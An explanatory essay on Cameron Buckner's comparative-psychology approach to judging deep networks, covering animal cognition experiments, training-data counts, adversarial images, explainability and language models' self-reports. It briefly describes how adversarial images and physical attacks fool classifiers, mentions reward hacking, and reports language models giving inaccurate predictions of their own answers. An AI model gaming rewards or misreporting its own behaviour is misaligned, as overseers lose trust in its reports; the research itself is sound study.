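# Cameron Buckner on studying artificial intelligence with the methods of comparative psychology

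## What Buckner takes from the study of animal minds

Comparative psychology is the experimental study of how the minds of different species resemble and differ from one another. For more than a century, its researchers have tried to work out whether chimpanzees, ravens or rats share particular human mental abilities, and they have learned a good deal about how such comparisons go wrong. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Florida, argues that people who compare artificial intelligence with human thinking are repeating some of the old mistakes and could avoid them by borrowing the rules that animal researchers developed. He focuses mainly on deep neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple connected units that learn a task by adjusting the strengths of the connections.

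Buckner has worked on both animal and artificial minds. His curriculum vitae (Buckner, 2024) lists degrees in computer science and philosophy from Texas Tech University, a doctorate in philosophy from Indiana University, many papers on animal cognition and, from 2018 onwards, a growing number on the philosophy of deep learning. He presented the proposal at the Philosophy of Science Association's meeting in Seattle in November 2018 and again at the Technical University of Munich in March 2019. In a short draft that May, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner (2019) answered three common criticisms of deep networks: that they need too much training data, that specially made images fool them, and that nobody can interpret their workings.

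The full article, *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, appeared online in 2021 and in print in 2023. In it, Buckner (2021) kept the three criticisms and added a fourth, reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward signal without doing the task the designers had in mind. He also added a section on why people compare minds. A philosopher may want to know how many ways nature or engineers can produce intelligence, or to sharpen a vague concept such as rationality. A court may need to settle an agent's legal status. A psychologist may use a network as a model of human thinking, and a medical researcher may want to predict what a treatment will do to a brain before trying it on patients. Each purpose requires a different kind of similarity. Some differences matter to none of them, such as a network's need for mains electricity or its ability to run without oxygen.

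Other researchers were already testing networks with methods from animal research when Buckner wrote. One group had built the Animal-AI Olympics, a virtual arena in which AI systems attempt dozens of tasks adapted from animal experiments, and another had called for a new science of "machine behaviour". Buckner's own contribution is to scrutinise the human side of the comparison. He thinks that AI researchers have examined machine performance sceptically but have seldom applied the same scepticism to the human performance they compare it with.

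### Why animal researchers need controls

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin named Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied who asked the questions and what the horse could see. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. He had been responding to small movements that people unintentionally made when his taps reached the right number. Hans did give correct answers, and nobody had cheated, but he was not doing arithmetic. Only a change in the set-up, which experimenters call a control, could reveal this.

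Research on theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as seeing or wanting to others, has faced a similar doubt. Chimpanzees, monkeys and birds of the crow family all behave differently around food when a rival can see it. In most of these experiments, however, the animal could also see the rival, so it might have reacted to the direction of the rival's head and eyes without any idea of what seeing is. The behaviour of western scrub-jays was harder to explain this way. They moved hidden food to new places if another jay had watched them hide it, even when no other jay was present for the move. Sceptics replied that the birds could have remembered the earlier gaze. *After 150 years of watching* adds that both explanations start from the same general experience of hiding food and losing it to thieves, so the birds' history alone cannot show which is right.

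Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, set out to remove the gaze altogether. They worked with ten hand-raised ravens at a research station in Austria. Ravens steal one another's stores, and a raven with a rival looking on tends to hide its food faster and then keep away from the hiding place. Each bird received food in one of two adjoining rooms. The wall between the rooms had two windows with wooden covers, and each cover had a peephole two centimetres across. The experiment had three conditions:

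| Condition | Window covers | Peepholes | Next room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Open | Both closed | A raven, visible and audible |
| Non-observed | Closed | Both closed | A raven, audible only |
| Peephole | Closed | One open | No raven; a hidden loudspeaker playing raven sounds |

Before the peephole trials, experimenters trained each raven to use a peephole. A person on the far side showed the bird a piece of cheese through the hole, hid it in the sand while the bird watched, and then let the bird in to search. A raven passed when it found the food within 30 seconds twice in a row on two consecutive days. One male was afraid of the peepholes and never passed, which left nine birds for the test. None of them had ever met another raven's gaze at a peephole, and no other raven was visible during the test.

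The nine birds acted as though a rival might be watching. They finished hiding their food faster than in the non-observed condition (p = 0.012) and returned less often to improve the hiding places (p = 0.024). Neither measure differed significantly from the observed condition, but this is weak evidence that the birds behaved the same way in both, because the comparison of hiding times gave p = 0.08 and a test with nine birds could easily miss a real difference. Still, a learned reaction to a visible gaze cannot explain the change, since there was no gaze to react to. Bugnyar and colleagues conclude that the ravens generalised from their own use of the peephole to what another bird could do with it.

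A sceptic could still doubt the result. In *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, Emery and Clayton (2016), who had run the scrub-jay experiment, call the raven study a significant step forward but list several problems. They write that hiding speed and return visits are not the usual ways ravens protect food, and that the team picked these measures after the fact. The peepholes were low enough that a bird might have noticed the empty room. The ravens may also have grown cautious simply because they heard an unseen bird in a strange situation. Emery and Clayton suggest placing the peepholes out of the bird's sight, or playing the sounds sometimes near the open peephole and sometimes at the back of the room.

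The team kept only the measures that had already separated the observed from the non-observed condition before any bird encountered a peephole, which partly answers the complaint about the choice of measures. The worry about strangeness is harder to dismiss. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that a frightened bird would have held back in general, whereas these ravens still hid food and went to look at their hiding places. But the loudspeaker played only when a peephole was open, and a trial with the loudspeaker on and both peepholes closed would have tested the point directly. The birds' abilities also had a clear limit, since as a group they showed no significant preference for hiding food against the part of the wall that the open peephole did not overlook (2.78 hiding places out of view on average against 1.78 in view).

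Another objection was that these ravens' skill might be a product of human upbringing, since people had raised them and controlled their food. The team answered that children also depend on their caregivers for food and receive constant social training, yet nobody concludes that a child's theory of mind is an artefact. Researchers have to apply the same standard to ravens and children, an idea that Buckner carried over to machines.

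### Two opposite errors and two rules

There are many possible readings between the claim that a raven understands seeing and the claim that it follows a learned rule. In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Dennett ranked such readings from least to most generous, using the alarm calls of vervet monkeys as his example. On the lowest, the killjoy interpretation, a call is a symptom of leopard-induced alarm and the monkey intends nothing by it. On higher readings, the monkey wants its companions to climb a tree, or wants them to believe that a leopard is near. On the highest, the romantic interpretation, it wants them to recognise that it wants them to believe this. Dennett advised drawing predictions from each reading. For example, if the call is only a symptom, a monkey should call even when no companions are in earshot.

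In both his preprint and his article, Buckner warns of false positives, which come from anthropomorphism, and false negatives, which come from anthropocentrism. Anthropomorphism means crediting a nonhuman with humanlike mental traits on too little evidence. The standard corrective is Morgan's Canon, named after C. Lloyd Morgan, one of the founders of comparative psychology. It forbids explaining an action by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it fairly. In practice the lower processes are reflexes, instincts and simple associative learning, and the experimenter has to devise a problem that an animal could not solve by any of them.

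Morgan's Canon has a strong and a weak reading. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), Buckner notes that many psychologists adopt the strong one, which treats the lower explanation as the default until someone disproves it. He prefers the weak reading, on which results that fit both the lower and the higher explanation leave the question open. The Clever Hans case supports the Canon on either reading. The difference matters in the raven case, where a sceptic who adopts the strong reading can keep any low-level account that controls have not yet excluded.

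Anthropocentrism here means denying a nonhuman a mental trait because it does not show the trait in the human way. Buckner distinguishes three habits that go by this name. Researchers may test animals only on tasks at which humans excel. They may count an animal as intelligent or interesting only if it behaves like a person. Or they may define a vague psychological term so that only human-level performance satisfies it. This last habit concerns him most. For example, if someone assumed that only animals that navigate by sight could have a mental map, they would rule out bats and dolphins, which might build such maps by echolocation. Buckner allows that a human-centred definition is sometimes right, most plausibly for language with recursive grammar.

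Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for a worse version, in which the critic defines an ability by human performance and also exaggerates that performance. Buckner's main example is the work of the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, a leading sceptic about theory of mind in chimpanzees. Povinelli and his colleagues require an animal to represent and reason about others' mental states across widely different situations, both competitive and cooperative. Yet Povinelli has also conceded that people do not rely on this ability in most of their everyday dealings with one another. A chimpanzee would therefore fail a test built on his definition for lacking an ability that explains little of ordinary human social life. Imperfect tracking of other minds is also not necessarily a defect. A low-ranking animal loses little by fleeing from a dominant one that turns out not to be angry, but missing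 real anger can be fatal, so a detector with many false alarms may serve it very well.

The exaggeration also makes unequal tests look equal. Buckner takes his examples from a 2007 review by the primatologist Christophe Boesch. Experimenters had tested children on a caregiver's lap, with members of their own species and culturally familiar materials. They had tested chimpanzees with human strangers behind Plexiglas and with unfamiliar artificial materials. There is some evidence that these differences matter, although anyone who assumes that human reasoning does not depend on its surroundings will think them trivial. Povinelli and a colleague reported in 1996 that their chimpanzees failed a range of theory-of-mind tasks. In 2008 another team reported that chimpanzees had passed some of the same tasks, and suggested that longer experience of working with people explained the difference.

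Buckner counters anthropofabulation with Hume's Dictum, a rule he takes from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume wrote that where humans and animals share a mental operation, "we must apply the same hypothesis to both". He complained that philosophers explained the mind by attributing to it thought too refined for animals, children and even ordinary people. Taken literally, the rule would beg the question, since the two sides dispute whether humans and animals share an ability. Buckner therefore applies it wherever some reasonable meaning of a disputed term could cover both humans and animals. The criteria must then be fair to both, which usually excludes verbal answers. The animals should have a history of learning as comparable as possible to that of the humans. Researchers should treat people's reports about their own thinking as behaviour to be explained, since such reports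 are often mistaken. The pass mark should be the typical performance of children and ordinary adults, which is well below the best human performance.

On the weak reading of Morgan's Canon, Hume's Dictum applies when researchers choose what to test for, and the Canon applies when they interpret the results. Researchers can still study exceptional human abilities under the Dictum, provided that they give those abilities separate names and do not present them as the only genuine form of a capacity.

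Its weak point is the mention of children, because the result depends on their age. Nearly any social animal will have a theory of mind if the standard is what a six-month-old can do, and none will if it is what a twenty-year-old can do. Buckner concedes that there is no general answer to which age to use. He suggests ages before children have had training that an animal could not receive, which he calls a modest heuristic. He also acknowledges that a biased argument can reach a true conclusion. If a critic is guilty of anthropofabulation, the critic's evidence is insufficient, but the animal or network may still lack the ability. Finding out requires measuring both humans and the animal or network, and such measurements seldom end the argument. Danón (2026), in *Animal Thought*, reports that controversies over how to interpret the evidence on animal minds still abound.

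### Competence, performance and "real" learning

Psychologists also handle unequal tests by distinguishing competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on one occasion under particular conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why fluent speakers stumble over long sentences when they know the grammar but run out of working memory. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected it. In his standard example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but this proves little because their motor control is poor. Psychologists found that babies do have expectations about falling by measuring how long they looked at puppet shows. The babies stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface.

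The same tool can confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might be because of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax. Since signing does not depend on the vocal tract, his failure counts as better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

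Firestone recommends three ways of making a comparison "species-fair". An experimenter can impose human limits on the machine, for example by removing a game-playing program's constant view of the whole map and its superhuman reaction times. The experimenter can also impose the machine's limits on people, for example by making them choose from a fixed list of answers. Where neither makes sense, people and machines may need different tasks, much as a study of reward gives water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults. He also applies the standard to the Animal-AI Olympics, warning that a gap between animals and programs in the arena will be hard to interpret unless somebody asks what limited the performance of each.

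The method does not always favour the machine. Firestone describes a study in which nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether one shape touched or enclosed another, but scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Sharper eyesight could not explain the human advantage, and the people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone takes the failure to reflect a deep difference between people and those networks.

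Buckner accepts the distinction with one reservation. What counts as the competence behind a task depends on who describes it, so a disagreement about values can be mistaken for a disagreement about facts. His example is a dispute in the late 1980s, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain how thoughts combine according to rules. According to one diagnosis he cites, Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a particular sort of explanation of that one phenomenon, while the network researchers wanted to explain many others. Experiments could not have settled which of these interests was right.

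When a critic says that a system lacks "real" or "genuine" learning, Buckner regards the word as a term of praise that the critic can redefine at will. He criticises a 2018 paper by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who argue that an agent has really learned something only if it can demonstrate what it has learned from formal definitions, as a mathematics student can prove a theorem. Buckner observes that children do not really learn to walk, talk or recognise objects by that standard.

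Buckner thinks such definitions also do practical harm. They encourage engineers to return to programs that encode expert knowledge by hand, such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but would have needed complete reprogramming to play anything else. They also settle questions that need evidence. Studies of mathematics students suggest that low-level perception and pattern matching play a larger part in their demonstrations than one would guess without studying them, so even the favoured example of real learning may not fit the definition cleanly. And a critic who relies on the adjective can make its definition stricter each time a system passes a test.

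Bringsjord's side can fairly reply, using Buckner's own section on purposes, that someone who needs software that can prove its answers correct has a good reason to care about that special kind of learning. The objection applies only to the further claim that nothing else counts as learning.

### What the argument leaves aside

Buckner says he wants to redirect attention to the questions most likely to produce fruitful research, and to draw general lessons about fair comparison. He does not try to show that deep networks think as humans do. If all his rebuttals succeed, they would remove four reasons for thinking that networks are fundamentally unlike human minds, but the claim that the two are alike would still need separate evidence.

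He also leaves out several of the most serious criticisms. These concern whether a network can combine known concepts into new ones on the spot (compositionality), transfer what it learns to radically different tasks, and tell causes from correlations. He treats all of these as open empirical questions, and grants that causal reasoning in particular might be thought to distinguish human cognition. He sets language aside because it needs an article or book of its own, although he was writing after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and expected the same biases to appear there. The article therefore deals mainly with systems that recognise images and play games.

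## Training data and adversarial images compared with human learning and vision

### How many examples a person learns from

Critics say that deep networks need too much data compared with people. Engineers usually train image-recognition networks on ImageNet, a database of 14 million pictures hand-labelled with more than 20,000 kinds of object. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned first from over 160,000 recorded games and then from more than 100 million games against versions of itself. Buckner estimates that Lee could not have played more than 50,000 games in his life. People also seem able to learn some things from a single example, which psychologists call one-shot learning. In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that people can recognise and redraw a new handwritten character after seeing it once.

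Buckner replies that critics undercount the human examples. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and each view can train the visual system separately, though we might intuitively count the whole session as one example. Studies of film suggest that people stop seeing smooth motion below about 10 to 12 images a second. At that rate, ten minutes contain 6,000 to 7,200 views. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, and sometimes recombines them. Recordings from sleeping rats show them mentally exploring routes through a maze that they never took when awake. Buckner thinks that, with replay included, the ten minutes might fairly count as tens of thousands of examples.

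The number is very rough, and Buckner admits that it is hard to decide what to count. The film studies measure when separate pictures merge into motion, which may have little to do with how often the brain learns from what it sees. He also cites the 200 to 400 milliseconds people take to become conscious of a stimulus, which would mean 1,500 to 3,000 views in ten minutes. Attention, he notes, starts to shift to a new stimulus in as little as 20 milliseconds, which would mean 30,000. Replay is even less certain. Buckner writes that the brain may repeat an experience many thousands of times, and if that held for every view, the total would run into the millions. Still, all of these figures are far above one, which is enough to show that the common-sense count is wrong.

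Even if people and networks learn from similar amounts of data, critics can still say that people learn more from less variety. At 10 views a second, an infant would need about 389 hours, or roughly a month of waking life, to match ImageNet's 14 million images. But successive views of a toy are nearly alike, whereas ImageNet has an average of about 700 different photographs for each kind of object. Infants see far fewer distinct objects of each kind and seldom hear a label for them. Networks also go through their training images many times, so a count that includes replay for the infant should include these repeats too.

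The method helps even less with Go. Lee would have had to replay every game of his life about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's 100 million games. Buckner could also count the moves a professional imagines without playing, much as the rats rehearsed routes they hadn't tried, but he gives no figure for them.

Buckner's better evidence comes from networks that copy these features of human learning. Networks trained on successive frames of video can use different views of one object as separate examples, and networks that replay earlier experiences from memory keep improving from the same data. Others learn without labels by predicting the hidden part of an object or the next moment of a scene. Buckner sees little sign that these gains have run out. The gains show that part of the data gap comes from how engineers train networks, but they don't show how large that part is.

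Buckner points out that adults who show one-shot learning by copying a new character after a single look have spent years reading and writing other characters. They have therefore had extensive earlier training, as have the networks that critics fault for needing it to do similar things. These critics prefer Bayesian programs, which weigh possible explanations of their input by probability. Designers write much of the high-level knowledge into these programs by hand. They sometimes take no position on where people get this knowledge and sometimes suggest that it is innate. Buckner doubts that genes could specify it, because the genome probably has room only for general wiring principles, such as those that help an image network recognise an object anywhere in a picture. He concludes that one-shot learning cannot count against networks until somebody works out how much practice and inherited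 structure it requires in people. Until then, it cannot count in their favour either.

Buckner has conceded that the gap is large for language. Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models, networks that learn to predict the next piece of text, are trained on "orders of magnitude more words than any child encounters". The training material is often trillions of words of text and computer code, whereas children mostly learn from speech. The toy calculation does little to narrow this gap, because a spoken word does not present thousands of different views as a toy does, so replay would have to make up nearly all of the difference.

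The gap matters for the old "poverty of the stimulus" argument about grammar. The sentences children hear fit many possible grammars, yet children settle on the right one without explicit correction, so some linguists infer that they are born with constraints specific to language. Millière and Buckner think that language models cast doubt on a stronger claim, that no learner could acquire syntax from data even in principle. They do not think that models trained on so much text directly challenge the argument about children. Small models trained under more childlike conditions could in principle do so, because researchers control all of such a model's training data and can, for example, test whether it learns a construction from indirect evidence alone.

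### Images that fool networks

Critics also argue that networks only appear to recognise objects. Their main evidence is the adversarial example, an input made or chosen so that a network misclassifies it, often with high confidence. In the best-known case, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and added a faint pattern of noise. The network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although people could see no difference. To make such an image, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's output and adjusts the pixels step by step towards a wrong label, keeping every change below a fixed limit. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the changes to the panda were smaller than one step on the 0 to 255 scale of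 ordinary image files, so those files could not store them.

A program makes "rubbish images" by varying a pattern, rather than altering a photograph, until a network labels it with high confidence. The network may label a collection of lines a "baseball" or coloured static an "armadillo". Rotating or rescaling the picture often defeats attacks like the one on the panda, which suggests to Buckner that networks are too sensitive to exact pixel positions. Rubbish images are harder to defeat, and many of them fool other networks with different designs and training data. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) describes related attacks that use physical objects, including stickers that made a network classify a stop sign as a yield sign, and patterned glasses that made a face-recognition network identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the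 time.

Goodfellow's team worried that networks were like a Potemkin village, working on ordinary pictures but failing on unusual ones. If so, a network can match human scores on photographs without learning anything like human categories.

### Whether the same images affect people

The argument assumes that such images do not affect people, and Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 participants. They altered photographs so that ten networks would mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake or broccoli for cabbage, and vice versa. They blurred the networks' input as the eye does, to bring the networks closer to human vision. The alterations were up to 32 steps on the 255-step scale. They were visible but too small to change what an unhurried viewer saw. Each picture appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns, and the participant chose between two labels.

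Visible noise might cause mistakes just by spoiling the picture, so the team added the same noise upside down as a control. The inverted noise changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Most participants did worse with upright noise than with inverted noise: 22 of 35 with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with the vegetables. In another condition neither label was correct, so a participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". In all three groups, people chose the noise's target label more often than chance.

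The effect was much weaker than in networks, and typical images did not fool people who had unlimited time. The team's supplement includes a cat that looks like a dog even after long viewing, but that cat already resembled a dog, and the team did not use it in the experiment.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one photograph and asked, for instance, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. In one experiment, with 389 participants, the noise in each version favoured a different wrong label. Participants could be asked about either label for the same pair, so a general preference for the clearer picture could not explain the answers. People leaned slightly in the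 direction that the networks predicted, even at the smallest change. They picked the expected picture on 52% of trials, against 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the images. People and networks therefore share some sensitivity to these patterns, but the patterns influence the networks far more.

Rubbish images seemed to offer stronger evidence that people and machines agree. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of them and asked which of two labels a machine had given each one. People picked the machine's label over a random one 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When people could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. The result hardly changed when the instructions asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine.

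Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks' answers look strange because of the task. An image-recognition network has to choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "none of these". A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for a dog, but the network cannot express this difference. When people also had to choose from a list, their answers resembled the network's. Buckner accepts this explanation and adds that the distinction is hard even for children and adult chimpanzees, and that nobody had trained the networks to make it. In his 2019 draft, he likened the mismatch to comparing one person's quick intuition with another's considered judgement.

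Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much less agreement. The 88% is the share of participants who beat chance, and with 48 labels a participant could do that by matching the machine on two of 48 images. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those who matched it on exactly one. On this measure, people guessing at random would score about 45%. Average agreement with 48 labels was only about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants in the two experiments of this kind agreed with the machine on half the images. A few pictures, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", looked like the object named.

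The Bristol team then changed the alternative labels that participants could choose from. For example, the network had labelled an image with a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", so the team also offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten images, participants' agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with similar-looking ones, where guessing would give 25%. The team had deliberately made the test hard by picking confusing labels by eye. But the network had given its answers with more than 99% confidence from a list of 1,000 labels that included the confusing ones. The team also made new static-like images, and participants did not agree with the network more often than chance on any of them.

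| Test | Average human agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone: rubbish images, one random alternative | 74% | 50% |
| Zhou and Firestone: rubbish images, network's second choice as the alternative | 62% | 50% |
| Zhou and Firestone: rubbish images, 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Dujmović and colleagues: ten rubbish images, three random alternatives | 49.8% | 25% |
| Dujmović and colleagues: the same images, three similar-looking alternatives | 28.5% | 25% |
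| Veerabadran and colleagues: pairs of photographs, smallest change | 52% | 50% |

A network labels a meaningless pattern because it has to choose from a list, but this does not fully explain its confidence. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the final step of a network's calculation exaggerates small differences between labels, and that people's pooled votes might look just as confident if they were processed the same way. This explanation could work only where the machine's label is also the most popular human choice, which was not the case for about three-quarters of the images when people chose from 48 labels.

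The two teams also disagree about the role of eyesight. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could find the gibbon in the altered panda, but they attribute this to the limits of the human eye, which would make it a failure of performance, not competence. Dujmović and colleagues answer that some attacks change an object's colour or turn it to an unusual angle, and that people see these changes and still recognise the object, so weak eyesight cannot be the main explanation.

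### Features that are useful to networks but not to people

Buckner also replies that the network's answer may not be a mistake, which does not require people and networks to see alike. He relies on Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry the image looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the mean of y · f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to match the correct label. It is robust if the mean stays above zero after an attacker has made the most damaging small change allowed to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that improves its accuracy, robust or not.

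To find out whether real photographs contain non-robust features, the team altered each training picture slightly so that a standard network gave it a different, randomly chosen label, then saved the picture with that label. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to any person. The team trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures, and it classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy. The visible dog could not have taught the network anything about cats, so the small alterations must have carried real information about cats.

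Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a network that they had trained to resist attacks. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly hard to fool. When they used a standard network's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. Non-robust features also help to explain why one image can fool many networks, because separately trained networks are likely to learn similar features. But Ilyas and colleagues note that another researcher had constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features, so these features do not explain every case.

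Buckner infers that people may ignore these features only because human perception or reasoning is not sharp enough to use them. If so, it is anthropocentric to call the network unintelligent for using them. He suggests that similar features may have helped AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, outperform human modellers.

If networks rely on real patterns that people cannot use, they may classify images correctly, but they recognise objects differently from people. Dujmović and colleagues cite networks' reliance on these patterns, called non-robust features, as evidence of this difference. The finding that networks use such patterns therefore answers the objection that they only appear intelligent, but it does not help Buckner answer the objection that their processing is unlike human thinking.

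### Signal, noise and artefacts

In the 2020 paper, Buckner qualifies the idea that these features are real discoveries. He begins with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every green emerald found so far equally supports the claim that emeralds are green and the claim that they are "grue", meaning green before some future date and blue after it. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has attuned people to similarities, such as greenness, that proved useful to their ancestors. Buckner points out that this does not rule out other useful similarities that people never evolved to notice, and networks may have found some.

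A feature can be useful for prediction, however, without belonging to the thing it predicts. Engineers call such a feature an artefact when the processing method introduced it. A viewer can use a lens flare to work out where the light was in a photographed scene, but the lens produced the flare. When Buckner was working in Germany, his cycling route passed through a forest where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. The aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but it was not a feature of the forest.

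Buckner's mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When smooth waves are added together to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, their sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot accurately shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Buckner thinks a deep network's layers could produce something similar. If so, non-robust features would be neither noise nor a discovery about cats.

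People cannot settle whether a feature is an artefact by checking whether they see it themselves. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most humans. What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. Lens flares usually spoil a photograph, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately put hundreds of them into a *Star Trek* film.

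Buckner proposes three ways to make progress. One is to classify the features and trace each type to the design choices that produce it, as researchers did with the checkerboard patterns that early image generators left in their pictures. Another is to train many different kinds of network on the same data and put more trust in features that appear in all of them. But nobody yet knows which design choices matter, so an artefact might appear in several networks only because they share the choice that causes it. This also limits what researchers can conclude when one adversarial image fools many networks.

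The third test is intervention. If scientists could use a pattern that a network found in proteins to make a protein fold in a chosen way, they would have strong evidence that the pattern is real. Treating Buckner's migraine, by contrast, would have changed nothing in the forest. Buckner does not strictly require intervention, since some sciences have to settle for patterns that hold up across many situations.

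## Opaque decisions and reward hacking compared with human judgement

Deep networks can have hundreds of layers and billions of adjustable connections. Critics call them black boxes because it is hard to tell what any one part contributes to a decision. Lawmakers and funders share this worry. The European Union's data protection regulation includes a "right to explanation" for people whose data an algorithm uses, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme on explainable AI. Buckner objects that critics seldom say what kind of explanation they want, who should receive it or how to tell whether it has succeeded. He adds that opacity counts against networks only if some obvious alternative does better, and critics usually have an adult human in mind as the alternative.

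Buckner divides DARPA's questions between explanatory and justificatory rationality. Explanatory rationality concerns what caused a decision, including why the model did something, why it did not do something else, and how a user can correct an error. Justificatory rationality concerns what makes a decision correct or trustworthy, including when the model succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and why its decision was the right one. A true account of what caused a decision might not justify it to a human reader, and a convincing justification might leave out everything that influenced the decision. Buckner thinks people overlook this because they assume that the reasons they give for their own actions are what caused those actions.

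Some of the questions about justification can be answered without looking inside the network. A hospital can learn a lot about when a diagnostic network fails by testing it on old cases. To correct an error, though, it usually helps to know the cause.

### How people explain themselves

Part of the case for calling networks opaque comes from pictures of what their units respond to. Activity maximisation makes these pictures by altering an image step by step until one chosen unit responds as strongly as possible, which is supposed to show what that unit detects. When Google researchers tried this in 2015 on an image network called Inception, they got chimeras such as "pig-snails" and "camel-birds". But in 2019 Carlos Ponce and colleagues applied such a method to neurons in a living monkey's brain and got similarly strange images. Buckner points out that people probably cannot call up the image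 that would most excite one of their own neurons, so it is unfair to compare these pictures with what people notice by introspection.

The monkey images show that odd pictures do not distinguish networks from brains. But they do little to help someone who wants to know why a network rejected their loan application, so Buckner also looks at the reasons people give for their decisions.

In 2018 Upol Ehsan and colleagues collected players' explanations of their moves in the video game Frogger, then trained a program to attach similar explanations to the moves of a game-playing network. They asked people to rank three versions of the agent: one that gave the humanlike explanations, one that announced each move, and one that reported its confidence as a number. People preferred the humanlike explanations, although these had no direct causal link to the network's decisions, and they liked an agent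 less the more accurately its statements reflected the causes of its moves. This is weak evidence that people prefer a pleasant story to the truth, because a confidence score explains very little even when it is accurate.

Buckner's evidence about how people explain their own behaviour is stronger. Surgeons sometimes cut the connections between the two halves of the brain to reduce seizures. Experimenters can show these patients an instruction such as "get up and walk" so that it reaches only the right half, and the patient gets up. The left half, which handles most language, does not receive the instruction, yet the patient may explain that they wanted to get a Coke from the kitchen. Psychologists call this confabulation. People with intact brains also confabulate in experiments on choice blindness. They choose between options, and the experimenter distracts them and hands them one they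 did not choose. Most readily explain why they picked it, often without noticing the switch. According to the theories Buckner favours, people explain their own behaviour mainly to win social acceptance, protect their self-esteem and guide what they do next.

Both experiments are designed so that the speaker cannot know what caused an action. They show that people can unknowingly invent reasons that sound just like ordinary ones, but not how often ordinary reasons are wrong. Buckner allows in a footnote that people who think aloud while solving a problem can give useful information about what they are attending to.

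### What language models report about themselves

Language models can answer questions about themselves, which makes the comparison with people more direct. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal, ten times each in separate chats. They chose the octopus in 37 of the 40 chats. In 12 new chats, he asked for their second-favourite animal first, and they chose the octopus in 11. When he then asked for their favourite, they mostly named crows or ravens.

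In ten of these chats the octopus had come second and another animal first. Schwitzgebel asked whether the model would have chosen the octopus if he had started by asking for its favourite animal. Every answer was no or probably not. He also asked how often the model would name the octopus as its favourite. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude had each named it ten times out of ten, but ChatGPT and Grok answered at or near 0%, and Claude gave estimates from 2% to 25%.

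Schwitzgebel asked about favourite animals rather than facts because a model could predict its answer to a factual question by knowing the fact. The test does not depend on models having real favourites. The models' errors resemble choice blindness, since most of them defended the ranking that the conversation had happened to produce. Their predictions about themselves were clearly unreliable. People may also misjudge how the order of questions affects them, but Schwitzgebel did not put the same questions to people, so the test does not show whether they would do better.

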